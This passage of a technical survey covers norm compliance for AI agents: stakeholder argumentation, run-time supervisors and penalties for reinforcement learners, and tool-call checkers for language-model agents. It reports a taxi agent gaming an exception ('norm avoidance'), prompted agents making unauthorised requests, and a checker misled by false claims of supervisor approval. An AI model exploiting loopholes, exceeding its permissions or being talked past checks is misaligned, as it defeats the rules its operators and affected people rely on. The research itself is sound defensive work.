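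Joyce's shop assistant has six norms. Norm 2, which forbids disclosing confidential information to other companies, conflicts with norm 4, which requires sharing information with a partner company. Norm 5, the duty to answer the phone, conflicts with norm 6, the duty to serve at the till. Norms 1 and 3, about working days and days off, conflict with no other norm. A program might colour norms 1, 2, 3 and 5 red and norms 4 and 6 blue. If blue scores higher, the assistant loses norms 1 and 3 unnecessarily. An improved version of the method prevents this by adding every norm that does not conflict with the norms of the chosen colour.

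The improved version still has another problem. Suppose norm 2 should prevail over norm 4, and norm 6 over norm 5. Red and blue then tie with one win each, and choosing either colour settles one conflict wrongly. The correct set combines norms 1, 2, 3 and 6, but the program can find it only if norms 2 and 6 happen to share a colour.

Joyce proved that the result is always admissible. Because every attack is mutual, each norm defends itself, so the proof guarantees only that the adopted norms do not conflict, not that they are the right ones. The printed formula for the later-rule principle also counts wins by the earlier norm, so anyone implementing it has to reverse the comparison. The method always returns an answer, but it may choose arbitrarily between tied colours. Another version curtails the losing norms instead of dropping them.

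### The Jiminy advisor

A smart speaker overhears plans that endanger many lives. Its maker, its user and the law may each require something different of it. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, propose a component for such cases and name it after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. It stores a separate set of norms for each stakeholder:

| Stakeholder | Condition | Result |
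|---|---|---|
| Law | The maker produced the speaker | The speaker must comply with the law |
| Law | The maker does business in Norway | Comply with the GDPR |
| User | The speaker collects data | Protect users' privacy |
| User | The speaker finds a serious threat | Report it |
| Maker | The speaker finds a serious threat | Collect data without users' explicit permission |
| Maker | The maker is registered in Norway | This counts as doing business in Norway |

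In the example, a maker registered in Norway produced the speaker, which collects data and has found a threat. An argument starts from facts like these and applies norms to reach a conclusion. The builder also lists which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy and complying with the law attack each other, and collecting data without permission is in mutual conflict with both privacy and the GDPR. Privacy also attacks reporting, and collecting data without permission attacks complying with the law, but these two attacks go only one way.

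The advisor looks for agreement in up to four stages.

1. **Separate norms.** The advisor first works out what each stakeholder wants. The law wants compliance and the maker wants to collect data. The user's two norms conflict, and privacy prevails because reporting does not attack it in return. Each stakeholder's conclusion clashes with the other two, so there is no agreement.
2. **Shared arguments.** The advisor puts all the arguments into one graph and looks for the largest admissible sets. It finds two: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy. Neither includes complying with the law, since that argument can't defend itself against the maker's attack.
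3. **Pooled norms.** Arguments can now combine norms from different stakeholders. The maker's norm establishes that it does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. This new argument attacks the maker's own wish to collect data. Three sets are now admissible: comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR; collect data and report; or protect privacy and follow the GDPR. Pooling has made the disagreement worse, with five clashes between these sets instead of two.
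4. **Priorities among stakeholders.** The advisor has its own norms for this stage. The law takes priority over the maker if the device collects data, and over the user if there is a serious threat. If there is no threat, the user takes priority over the law. The advisor applies these priorities to the attacks and checks which of the three sets is still a largest admissible set. Only one passes: comply with the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR.

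The speaker therefore reports the threat, does not protect the user's privacy and does not collect data without permission. The advisor can explain this decision by tracing the attacks between arguments. Only the privacy argument attacked the argument for reporting, and the law's argument defeated the privacy argument.

Pooling can also help resolve conflicts. In a variant of the example, the law has no GDPR norm but permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Permissions take precedence over obligations in this system because they represent exceptions. Combined with the maker's norm, the permission defeats both the privacy argument and the maker's argument. The third stage then ends with a single set (comply with the law and report), so the advisor does not need to rank the stakeholders.

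The result depends heavily on the builder's list of clashes. Complying with the law does not obviously rule out protecting privacy, especially as the GDPR itself protects privacy. If the builder removes this clash from the original example, the privacy argument survives the fourth stage and still attacks reporting. The speaker then protects privacy and does not report the threat.

The priorities among stakeholders need the same scrutiny. If the speaker has established that there is no threat, the user takes priority over the law, so the advisor recommends protecting privacy and following the GDPR but rejects the general duty to comply with the law. This may be acceptable in a moral advisor, which treats the law as one stakeholder among several. A builder who needs legal compliance should put the statutes in a legal filter and use Jiminy for the choices that the law leaves open.

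Liao and colleagues guard against the possibility that a stakeholder could classify a situation so as to activate a priority in its own favour. The advisor accepts a priority only if the facts and classifications behind it are justified before any priority applies.

Even the fourth stage can leave no set of arguments or several conflicting ones. Liao and colleagues then suggest either letting the agent choose freely or passing on the obligations from as many sets as can be combined without conflict, but they do not settle which is better. Free choice is a poor default for legal rules, because the agent would follow its own preferences in the cases where the law is hardest to apply. The process can also run out of time, since the number of candidate sets can grow exponentially from one stage to the next. For a self-driving car, they propose using the best recommendation available at a deadline.

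The advisor also covers only situations that its stakeholders foresaw. If no norm's conditions are met, it treats the situation as morally harmless and leaves the decision to the agent. The evidence for the design is a set of proofs and this worked example. It is not yet known which conditions guarantee agreement at each stage.

### Asking a person

When a program can't settle a conflict, it can at least describe the conflict and the possible solutions to someone who can. Vasconcelos and colleagues illustrate this with a rescue mission. The commander of team A must evacuate stranded aid workers, but its helicopters may not fly in bad weather. Team B's helicopters are not affected by the weather, but team A may not share the intelligence that team B would need. The program works out two solutions:

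- Exempt this commander's flight to this location from the weather ban.
- Exempt information about this location from the secrecy rule, for one contact in team B.

Both solutions remove a contradiction, and the program has no basis for choosing between them, but the commander can see that one endangers a helicopter crew and the other risks exposing a secret. The second solution is also incomplete as printed. Team A's commander still has the duty to evacuate the workers, which includes flying there, so the commander would have to transfer that duty to team B as well.

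The person who answers needs authority over the conflicting rules. A commander may be able to waive a secrecy rule, but a shop's customer cannot decide which of two statutes prevails. The answer may also be right only for the current case, so the program should not turn it into a general priority without asking.

Stakeholders can also state their choices in advance. Liao and colleagues describe a web form that presents possible dilemmas and records what each stakeholder would choose. The form is easy to understand but practical only for a small number of situations. A program could try to predict further answers from earlier ones, much as Dann and colleagues learned how users wanted an agent to schedule its intentions. That would suit a conflict between two household rules that the user made, but a user's past choices or personal values are not evidence of which of two statutes prevails.

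The agent also needs to know what to do while it waits. The shop can move the disputed invoices to a locked archive until its lawyer replies. It may be breaking the 2024 statute in the meantime, but it can still delete the invoices later, and it could not restore them if it deleted them now.

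## Adding norms to agents trained by reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by trial and error has no plans in which a programmer could test a legal condition, and no list of preferences for a reviewer to compare with the law. Its builder can still add norms by penalising breaches while the agent learns, or by having a separate component screen the agent's actions while it runs.

### How rewards become a policy

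Most of the work on this problem uses Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) · Q(*s*, *a*) + α · (*r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)).

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The discount factor γ works as before, and the learning rate α controls how much each experience changes the estimate.

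The usual test case is the arcade game Pac-Man, which is played in a maze. Pac-Man gains 10 points for each food pellet it eats, loses 1 point per move, gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. A power pellet makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man gains 200 points for each scared ghost it eats. Suppose the agent values a move onto a scared ghost at 50, its highest estimate for any move in the next state is 100, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The move earns 200 − 1 = 199 points, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (199 + 0.9 × 100) = 73.9.

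After many such updates, the agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state. The agent now hunts ghosts, but its program contains no statement of this preference that a reviewer could read or delete. The preference is encoded in a table with an entry for every state and action if the maze is small, or in the weights the agent gives to features such as the distance to the nearest ghost if the maze is large.

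### The normative supervisor

Neufeld and colleagues designed their normative supervisor for agents that have finished training. In "vegan" Pac-Man, the only norm is a ban on eating ghosts. The supervisor and the agent repeat five steps at every move.

1. **Facts.** The supervisor translates the state into facts. For example, Pac-Man is at (2, 3), a ghost is at (2, 5), and the ghost is scared.
2. **Rules for this state.** It generates the constitutive rules that matter here. The ghost could move to (2, 4), so moving north counts as eating it.
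3. **Proof.** The theorem prover SPINdle combines these rules with the ban and concludes that Pac-Man must not move north.
4. **Filter.** The supervisor removes every forbidden action. If one action is obligatory, only that one remains.
5. **Choice.** The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

This legal filter uses learned values instead of written preferences. The second step is deliberately cautious, because the ghost may well move elsewhere.

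Sometimes every action breaks a rule, for example when Pac-Man is in a tunnel between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then scores each action in turn. It adds the assumption that the action is obligatory, reruns the prover and reads from the log what happened to each rule:

score = rules applied − rules defeated.

A rule that forbids the action conflicts with the assumption and counts as defeated. The supervisor forwards the action with the highest score, or all of them if several tie. The score weights every rule equally, however serious the breach.

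Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested this mechanism in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) with a contrary-to-duty rule: if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must stand still while doing so. In one recorded position, a scared ghost was directly to the east and another was around a corner to the northwest, so every available action broke the ban. Moving east or west also broke the new rule, so the supervisor recommended only standing still.

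### Seven rule sets for Pac-Man

The same study compared rule sets over 1,000 games each, using an agent that had learned from 250 games without norms. The maze had 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. The highest possible score was 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 | – |
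| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 | 43 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | about 790 | 0 |
| Vegetarian, and avoid places where a breach may be unavoidable | 90.1% | 1,361 | about 810 | 0 |
| Vegan, but after one breach any ghost is allowed | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 | 55 |
| Vegan, but after one breach ghosts of that colour are allowed | 90.6% | 1,216 | 68 | 57 |
| Vegan, and do not enter the cells with power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
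| Vegan, and do not enter the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan rule cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly changed the share of games won. The supervisor saves a report of the game state whenever no action complies with the rules. In nearly all the reports, Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts, and Neufeld and colleagues proved that the only other possible trap is a dead end. A reviewer can use such logs to distinguish unavoidable breaches from faults in the rules.

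A violation goes unreported when Pac-Man and a ghost move onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it, but the supervisor checked the move before the ghost was scared, so the move appeared lawful.

Neufeld and colleagues attribute the extra breaches under the two permissive rule sets to the agent's learning. They think the points from permitted ghosts drew the agent into more traps. But the difference between 43 breaches and 55 or 57 in 1,000 games is small enough to be due to chance. They propose withholding the reward for anything gained by a breach, which makes sense even if the difference is due to chance.

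Another agent's training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. Without any rules, it avoided both kinds and ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor had less to correct because the agent's preferences already agreed with the ban. With the supervisor, it ate 20 ghosts and scored 1,217, slightly more than the ghost-hunting agent scored under the same ban.

### Duties that need preparation

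The two rule sets about power pellets were meant to prevent traps altogether, since Pac-Man can't eat ghosts that are never scared. Pac-Man obeyed both but lost most of its games. One rule set banned whole areas, which made winning impossible because some of the food was inside them. The other banned only the cells with the power pellets and left every food pellet within reach, but Pac-Man still won only 13.9% of its games.

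Part of the reason is that the ban created four more places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man. The other part is a general weakness of filters. The learned policy still ranked the route through the power pellet highest, so when the supervisor removed that move, the agent took its second choice, which was sometimes to stand still. In the next state it faced the same problem and stood still again, until a ghost caught it.

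*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car following a road that leads through private land. The filter stops the car at the boundary, and it has to turn back, although it could have taken another road from the start.

Duties with deadlines cause a worse problem for the filter. Suppose a merchant must reach the market by sunset and can take a short road or a long one. At noon, both roads are lawful, so the filter allows both. Each step along the long road is also lawful, until the sun sets and no action can prevent the breach. The same would happen to a purchasing agent that lawfully spends its money on Monday and owes a payment on Friday.

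A coder can sometimes add a rule against entering the trap. This works for a few cells in a maze, but in most settings nobody could list every early decision that makes a later duty impossible. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also points out that it can be right to commit a minor breach now to avoid a serious one later. A filter that compares only the current actions will never do this.

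### Letting the prover set the penalties

An agent can learn to prepare if its training includes penalties for breaches. A builder who attaches these penalties by hand is likely to miss situations in which several rules combine, so Neufeld uses the theorem prover to assign them. During training, the agent can take any action, but it receives a fixed penalty whenever the prover shows that the action was forbidden.

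The test was a version of Pac-Man with a more abstract norm, which requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person is not benevolent, and a blue ghost counts as a person. The prover uses these statements to derive which moves to penalise, so the builder never has to mark them individually.

The agent learns two sets of Q-values, one for the task and one for the penalties, which it must then combine in one of two ways. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives a numerical example about a self-driving taxi. A customer is waiting beside a city road with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Stopping on the road is illegal because there is a parking space nearby.

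| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

- **Weighted sum.** The agent subtracts *w* points per expected violation. Stopping on the road is then worth 100 − *w*, so the taxi obeys only if *w* is greater than 40.
- **Lexicographic ordering.** The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then takes the one with the highest reward. This gives 50 km/h whatever the rewards are. The name comes from dictionaries, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

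Both differ from a filter because the violations are predictions about the whole future, not only the next step.

Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are the most compliant, because doubling the penalty doubles every policy's total and leaves their order unchanged. The builder therefore doesn't need to tune the penalty when using the lexicographic method. In a weighted sum, however, a penalty that is too small has the same effect as a weight that is too small, so the builder still has to set one number correctly.

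In a maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, both methods learned the same policy. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more.

| Norms in training | Supervisor at run time | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

The supervisor alone lowered the agent's score by 417 points per game. Only about 170 of those points came from ghosts it no longer ate, and most of the rest came from lost games. Training with the norms avoided this drop but left 142 breaches. Combining the two gave the highest score and the most wins, with a single breach of the accidental kind, in which a ghost turns scared in the same instant that it is eaten.

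The results in the larger maze are less clear. Under a ban on eating either ghost, the agents ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games with the supervisor alone, 34 with norms in training alone and 21 with both. Average scores were between 1,204 and 1,228. The difference between 43 and 34 could be due to chance, but the one between 43 and 21 probably is not.

Lexicographic ordering failed in the larger maze. Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not eat a ghost. A strict priority would keep the delivery robot in its depot for the same reason.

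An agent's inputs also limit what it can learn. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the norm-trained agent in the larger maze still avoided them. Its features recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colours, so it could not treat blue and orange ghosts differently. With separate features for each colour, it ate the blue ghosts but also 20 orange ones. A builder therefore has to check that the agent's inputs include every fact a norm depends on.

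### Counting violations

A fixed penalty for any breach can't teach an agent to obey a contrary-to-duty obligation. Suppose the delivery robot must deliver today and must tell the customer if it doesn't. Telling the customer and doing nothing both breach the duty to deliver, so the prover marks both as forbidden. The robot receives the same penalty for each and therefore has no reason to tell the customer.

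Neufeld (2024) solves this in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* by counting the violations each action causes in a given state. Under this method, telling the customer incurs one penalty and doing nothing incurs two. The agent can also compare one breach today with two next week, which the original supervisor could not do.

Calling a theorem prover after every step is slow when training takes thousands of games. Neufeld therefore also constructs a "normative filter", a function that gives the prover's answers without running it each time, and reports that this makes training dramatically faster. The same function can replace the prover when the agent runs.

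### Restraining bolts

The prover evaluates an action from the current state, which does not show whether a deadline is running. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, proposed a method that can track rules with deadlines. The name comes from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An authority writes rules in a temporal logic for finite sequences of events, using its own description of the world, which may differ from the agent's. The agent earns a reward when it satisfies a rule.

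A small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur, keeps track of each rule. For the duty to reach the market by sunset, it works as follows:

- It starts in the state "no duty". When the merchant is at home, it moves to "duty open".
- If the merchant reaches the market first, it returns to "no duty".
- If the sun sets first, it registers a breach.

The agent's own state now includes the state of the automaton. The learning program therefore treats the same crossroads with and without an open duty as two different situations, each with its own Q-values. Over many attempts, the consequence of missing the sunset deadline comes to affect the Q-values at the crossroads, where the merchant can still choose the short road.

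#### Why rewards for compliance backfire

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that the original version does not work properly with conditional norms. A rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" is satisfied at every step the agent spends away from trees. Their 2024 paper, *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, gives a small example. A merchant can collect ore and wood, each worth 50, and sell them at the market for 100 each, but must first escape from an area with bandits. The rule forbids cutting wood, and each step without a breach earns a reward *r*.

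1. The merchant gives up the wood only if *r* > 50 + 100γ⁶. With γ = 0.9, *r* must exceed 103.1.
2. The merchant can also stay with the bandits and make hopeless attempts to flee, collecting *r* each time. Leaving is worth more only if *r* is below 60.0.

No value of *r* meets both conditions. A reward large enough to protect the trees also makes it profitable to waste time.

Their solution is to punish breaches instead. Each automaton now watches for a violation, and the agent's reward becomes

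*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − Σ *r*ᵢ,

where the sum covers the norms breached at that step. In the example, the penalty still has to exceed 103.1, but the upper limit disappears because the merchant earns nothing by staying with the bandits. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who defined an obligation as something whose breach necessarily leads to a sanction.

#### Three case studies

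Neufeld and colleagues tested these normative restraining bolts in a larger merchant game, training the agent for 5,000 rounds in each case.

- **A contrary-to-duty obligation.** The merchant must avoid dangerous areas (penalty 5) and, if attacked in one, must hand over the goods and not fight (penalty 120). The game forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second area, although the route through it offered more resources.
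- **An exception.** Cutting wood carries a penalty of 100, but a merchant with no wood may cut some. The permission works by paying back the 100. The merchant cut wood exactly once.
- **A deadline.** Arriving at the market after sunset carries a penalty of 50. The merchant took a shorter and less profitable road and arrived on time.

The first result depends on the automaton resetting after each breach, so that a second breach brings a second penalty. Without the reset, the merchant faced no further penalty after entering the first dangerous area, so it entered the second one too.

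The penalties came from trial and error and are a poor measure of how serious each breach is. The penalty for breaking the duty not to fight is 24 times the penalty for breaking the main duty, because fighting earns a large reward in this game. The refund for the exception also needs to be chosen carefully, since a refund larger than the penalty would reward the merchant for cutting wood.

#### Computed penalties and larger environments

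In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced trial and error with an algorithm for setting penalties. They used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), making each norm an objective with its own Q-values. The builder ranks the norms, and the algorithm derives penalties that make the agent follow the higher-ranked norm when two conflict. Neufeld and colleagues proved that a maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted number of breaches of every norm at once. Such a policy exists if every state has an action that is best for all the norms.

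Because the Q-values are separate, the builder can also suspend a norm after training by setting its weight to zero, and reinstate it by restoring the weight. Adding a norm that the agent has never trained with still requires more training.

The main obstacle is the size of the learning program's table, which needs an entry for every combination of the agent's state and the states of all the automata. Ten automata with three states each can make the table 59,049 times larger. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore use neural networks to estimate the values or the policy directly. The algorithm for computing penalties does not work at this scale, so their program searches for good penalties by trying out samples.

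They also abandoned the strict ranking of norms. When some risk of violating the top norm is unavoidable, an agent that ranks norms strictly will ignore its task and all other norms to reduce that risk slightly. In their version, a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one, and they report that this improved overall performance in Pac-Man. In legal applications, this trade-off needs a limit where a norm protects people from injury.

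The method also assumes that another program, such as an image-recognition system, correctly labels each state with the facts that the norms mention. If that program fails to detect a red light, the agent receives no penalty for driving through it.

### Stakeholders as judges

In March 2026, Benoît Alcaraz presented a thesis that pairs a learning agent with an adviser based on Jiminy, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In this design, called π-NoCCHIO, models of the stakeholders argue after each step about whether a norm applied to the state that the agent has reached. In the taxi example, the argument about stopping on the road runs as follows:

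1. The norm forbids stopping on the road.
2. The taxi company's model replies that taxis are an exception, because they have to pick up passengers. It withdraws the exception for taxis that are off duty.
3. The police model replies that the exception lapses if there is a parking space nearby or the road is a fast one.
4. There is a parking space, so the exception fails and the norm stands. The taxi has stopped, which counts as one violation.

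The agent learns expected rewards and expected violations separately and chooses between actions lexicographically. Jiminy itself recommends actions in advance, which is difficult when their results are uncertain. Judging results is easier, and the agent then learns which actions tend to lead to them.

The stakeholders' models are needed only during training, so a taxi company can keep its internal policies out of the finished vehicle. After an accident, an investigator can reconnect the models to see which norms applied.

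Alcaraz tested the design on a 10 by 10 grid with three norms, which covered speeding, stopping and driving on the pavement. After two million steps of training, which took about ten minutes, the taxi broke no norm and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In another version of the grid, it earned the maximum. The design therefore works on a small problem, but the experiments compare only two variants of it with each other, not with a run-time supervisor or an ordinary learning agent.

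Agents can exploit exceptions to norms. In one example, the speed limit did not apply to a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, because the passenger counted as late. In a version where waiting for the passenger carried no penalty, the taxi delayed the pick-up until evening so that it could drive fast. The thesis calls this norm avoidance and devotes a later chapter to countering it. A filter would not have prevented it, since each step complied with the norms.

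A second variant of the agent tolerates a small number of violations. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent rejects only the third action and takes the second, which has the higher reward of the remaining two. When the taxi agent had a tolerance of 1, it took a short cut across the pavement. The agent selects each action without tracking how much of the tolerance it has already used, so a tolerance of 1 does not limit it to one violation per trip.

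In the thesis, an operator can also switch a norm on or off while the agent runs. To train the taxi for this, Alcaraz switched the speed limit on at random in 10% of cases, and the taxi learned to obey the limit whenever it was on. An attacker who gained access to the switch could also use it, so Alcaraz suggests not making the most sensitive norms switchable.

### Comparing the methods

| | Supervisor at run time | Prover-set penalties in training | Normative restraining bolts |
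|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Blocks every action that the prover finds forbidden, if a lawful one exists | Fewer breaches, but some avoidable ones remain | For ranked norms, fewest expected breaches if learning succeeds |
| Task score | 25 in the tiny maze, 1,216 in the large one | 434 and 1,228 | The merchant tests report routes, not scores |
| Rule changes | Take effect at the next step | Need retraining | Need retraining, except that the 2025 version can suspend and restore norms |
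| Cost per step after training | About 1 millisecond, or 46 if no action complies | No prover needed | One step of each automaton |
| Duties that need preparation | Missed | Learned, if the state shows the breach | Learned, including deadlines |

The supervisor's times come from theories that rarely had more than 50 rules, so a large statute would take longer. The prover's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, an advantage over several of the conflict-resolution methods above.

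Only the supervisor's guarantee holds regardless of how well the agent has learned, though it still depends on how the state is translated into facts, as the example of the ghost on the power pellet shows. The proof for restraining bolts is about the best possible policy, which an agent in a complex environment may never find.

For most applications, the builder should both train the agent with the norms and keep a supervisor as a backstop. If the law adds a prohibition, the supervisor can enforce it the same day, but the agent may perform badly until it has retrained, as Pac-Man did when it could no longer enter the power-pellet cells. The supervisor can only remove actions, so if the law permits something the agent has learned to avoid, the agent will go on avoiding it until its builder retrains it.

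## Checking the actions of language-model agents against rules

An agent that runs on a language model writes its plans as text as it goes along, instead of following hand-written ones. Its preferences are implicit in the model's weights, where a builder can't read them, and it has no table of learned Q-values from which to choose the next-best action when a rule excludes the best one. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a request to cancel a certain booking. A program can compare these requests with rules far more easily than it can interpret the model's text.

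### Rules in the prompt

The simplest method is to put the rules in the model's prompt, but the model can still break them, so they work more like advice. Models also reason imperfectly about norms. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models have human-like biases, such as judging an argument's logic partly by its subject matter.

The benchmark τ²-bench measures how well agents keep to a written policy while serving simulated customers. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent receives a company policy in ordinary language and tools for looking up and changing data. Some tasks require it to refuse a request that violates the policy, and others to carry out a request correctly. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) put an airline's policy in the prompt and gave agents four attempts at each of 50 tasks. GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on 46% of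 the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### A checker between the agent and its tools

Several research groups have therefore placed a separate checker between the agent and its tools. It works in four steps:

1. The checker intercepts a tool call before it takes effect.
2. It collects the context, such as earlier calls, their results and the conversation with the user.
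3. It evaluates the call against the rules.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, asks a person, or tells the model what to correct. The model can then propose another action.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. A rule names an event, the conditions to test and the response. The duty to buy only from certified vendors could look like this:

```
rule @certified_vendor
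trigger place_order
check
    !is_certified_vendor
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A person has to approve any order from an uncertified vendor before the agent places it. The other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action, and have the model re-examine its plan. A programmer has to supply the function that tests whether a vendor is certified.

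Wang and colleagues tested the language in eight driving scenarios in which an automated car had broken traffic law or got stuck. The car passed every run with hand-written rules, but only five of the scenarios with rules written by OpenAI's o1. One of o1's rules was supposed to limit the speed in fog or rain but applied only to the fast lane.

In a test on a household robot, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task. Without them, the robot had carried out 79% of the breakage tasks. The rules also reduced completion of safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a whole robot task took about 10 seconds.

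Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start from policy documents. A language model extracts rules and translates them into linear temporal logic, and the system then learns a weight for each rule. It compares two situations, one in which the agent takes the proposed action and one in which it does not. A situation's probability is proportional to

exp(Σ θᵣ),

where the sum covers the weights θᵣ of the rules that the situation satisfies. The checker allows the action if

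P(with the action) − P(without it) ≥ ε,

and a higher ε makes it stricter.

The weights limit the damage from badly extracted rules, but they also allow one rule to override another. Suppose a refund would break a rule on identity checks with weight 2 and satisfy a rule on prompt refunds with weight 3. With ε = 0, the checker allows the refund. For legal rules, it would be better to correct the faulty extractions and treat the remaining prohibitions as binding. Chen and colleagues report that the system detected 90.1% of rule violations and had a false-positive rate of 4.8%. It used 58.2% less computing time than earlier guardrails, but this figure does not show how long the checks delay an agent.

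### Rules that depend on the conversation

Many company rules concern what people have said. An airline's agent may book a flight only after the customer has confirmed the details, but the tool call that books the flight is the same whether or not the customer confirmed them. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results.

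They also proved how much a checker loses by ignoring this history. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies given both. If we measure error by the squared difference between the checker's estimate and the truth, a checker that sees only *A* has an unavoidable extra error of

E[ Var( *p*(*H*, *A*) | *A* ) ].

If only half of all identical booking calls follow a confirmation, the best estimate from the call alone is 0.5, with an average error of 0.25. A checker that reads the conversation correctly has no error.

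PolicyGuard is a second language model that reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for each tool. If it blocks a call, it names the missing step. Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, an earlier system whose generated code has no access to the conversation. The table gives the number of airline tasks in which the agent succeeded on all four attempts.

| Agent | Refusals (of 24): no checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Actions (of 26): no checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
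|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 19 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

ToolGuard improved refusals but made Claude fail eight more tasks that required an action. It blocked 71% to 79% of the calls that would change data, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. PolicyGuard added two to four turns to conversations of about 20 turns.

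PolicyGuard helped much less outside the airline tasks. In the benchmark's 88 telecom tasks, GPT 5.4 refused reliably in 8 without PolicyGuard and 9 with it. A language model can also be deceived. Reliable refusals with PolicyGuard fell from 24 to 21 when simulated airline customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep the decision itself in formal logic. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. Rules in Datalog, a relative of Prolog, query this graph. A rule that blocks a protected request without prior approval reads:

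```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

In one test, five cooperating agents assessed the side effects of drugs and needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels. When the rule was only in their prompts, they made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs, with at least one in every run. With FORGE, they made none and still answered every question correctly. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, mainly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

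On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 82.5% to 81.0% in the airline tasks. In tasks where FORGE blocked nothing, Palumbo and colleagues attribute the differences to chance. FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to make a decision.

The weak point is turning a conversation into facts. Kang and colleagues criticise PCAS, a related system by Palumbo and colleagues, because its airline policy detects statements by searching for words on a hand-made list. A customer who says "go ahead" instead of "yes" may not count as having agreed. FORGE lets a developer use a classifier instead, which handles paraphrases better but can make mistakes.

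### Unclear policies and missing steps

An agent can get a low benchmark score without breaking a rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that 7 of the 50 tasks depend on unclear passages in the airline policy. For example, customers may not change a basic economy flight, but they may upgrade its cabin, and customers in higher cabins may change their flights. The policy does not specify whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight.

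The benchmark accepts only one answer to each task. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of its attempts at the clear tasks and 32.1% at the unclear ones. A later version kept the policy but changed the instructions for individual tasks. It allows the upgrade trick in one task and forbids it in another, under the same clause.

The retail policy also has gaps, but they cause no trouble because the shop's software rejects the doubtful actions. For instance, the policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the software blocks any further change. Software can enforce simple rules this way, but the airline's rules on refunds and compensation are too complex for its tools, so the agent has to interpret them.

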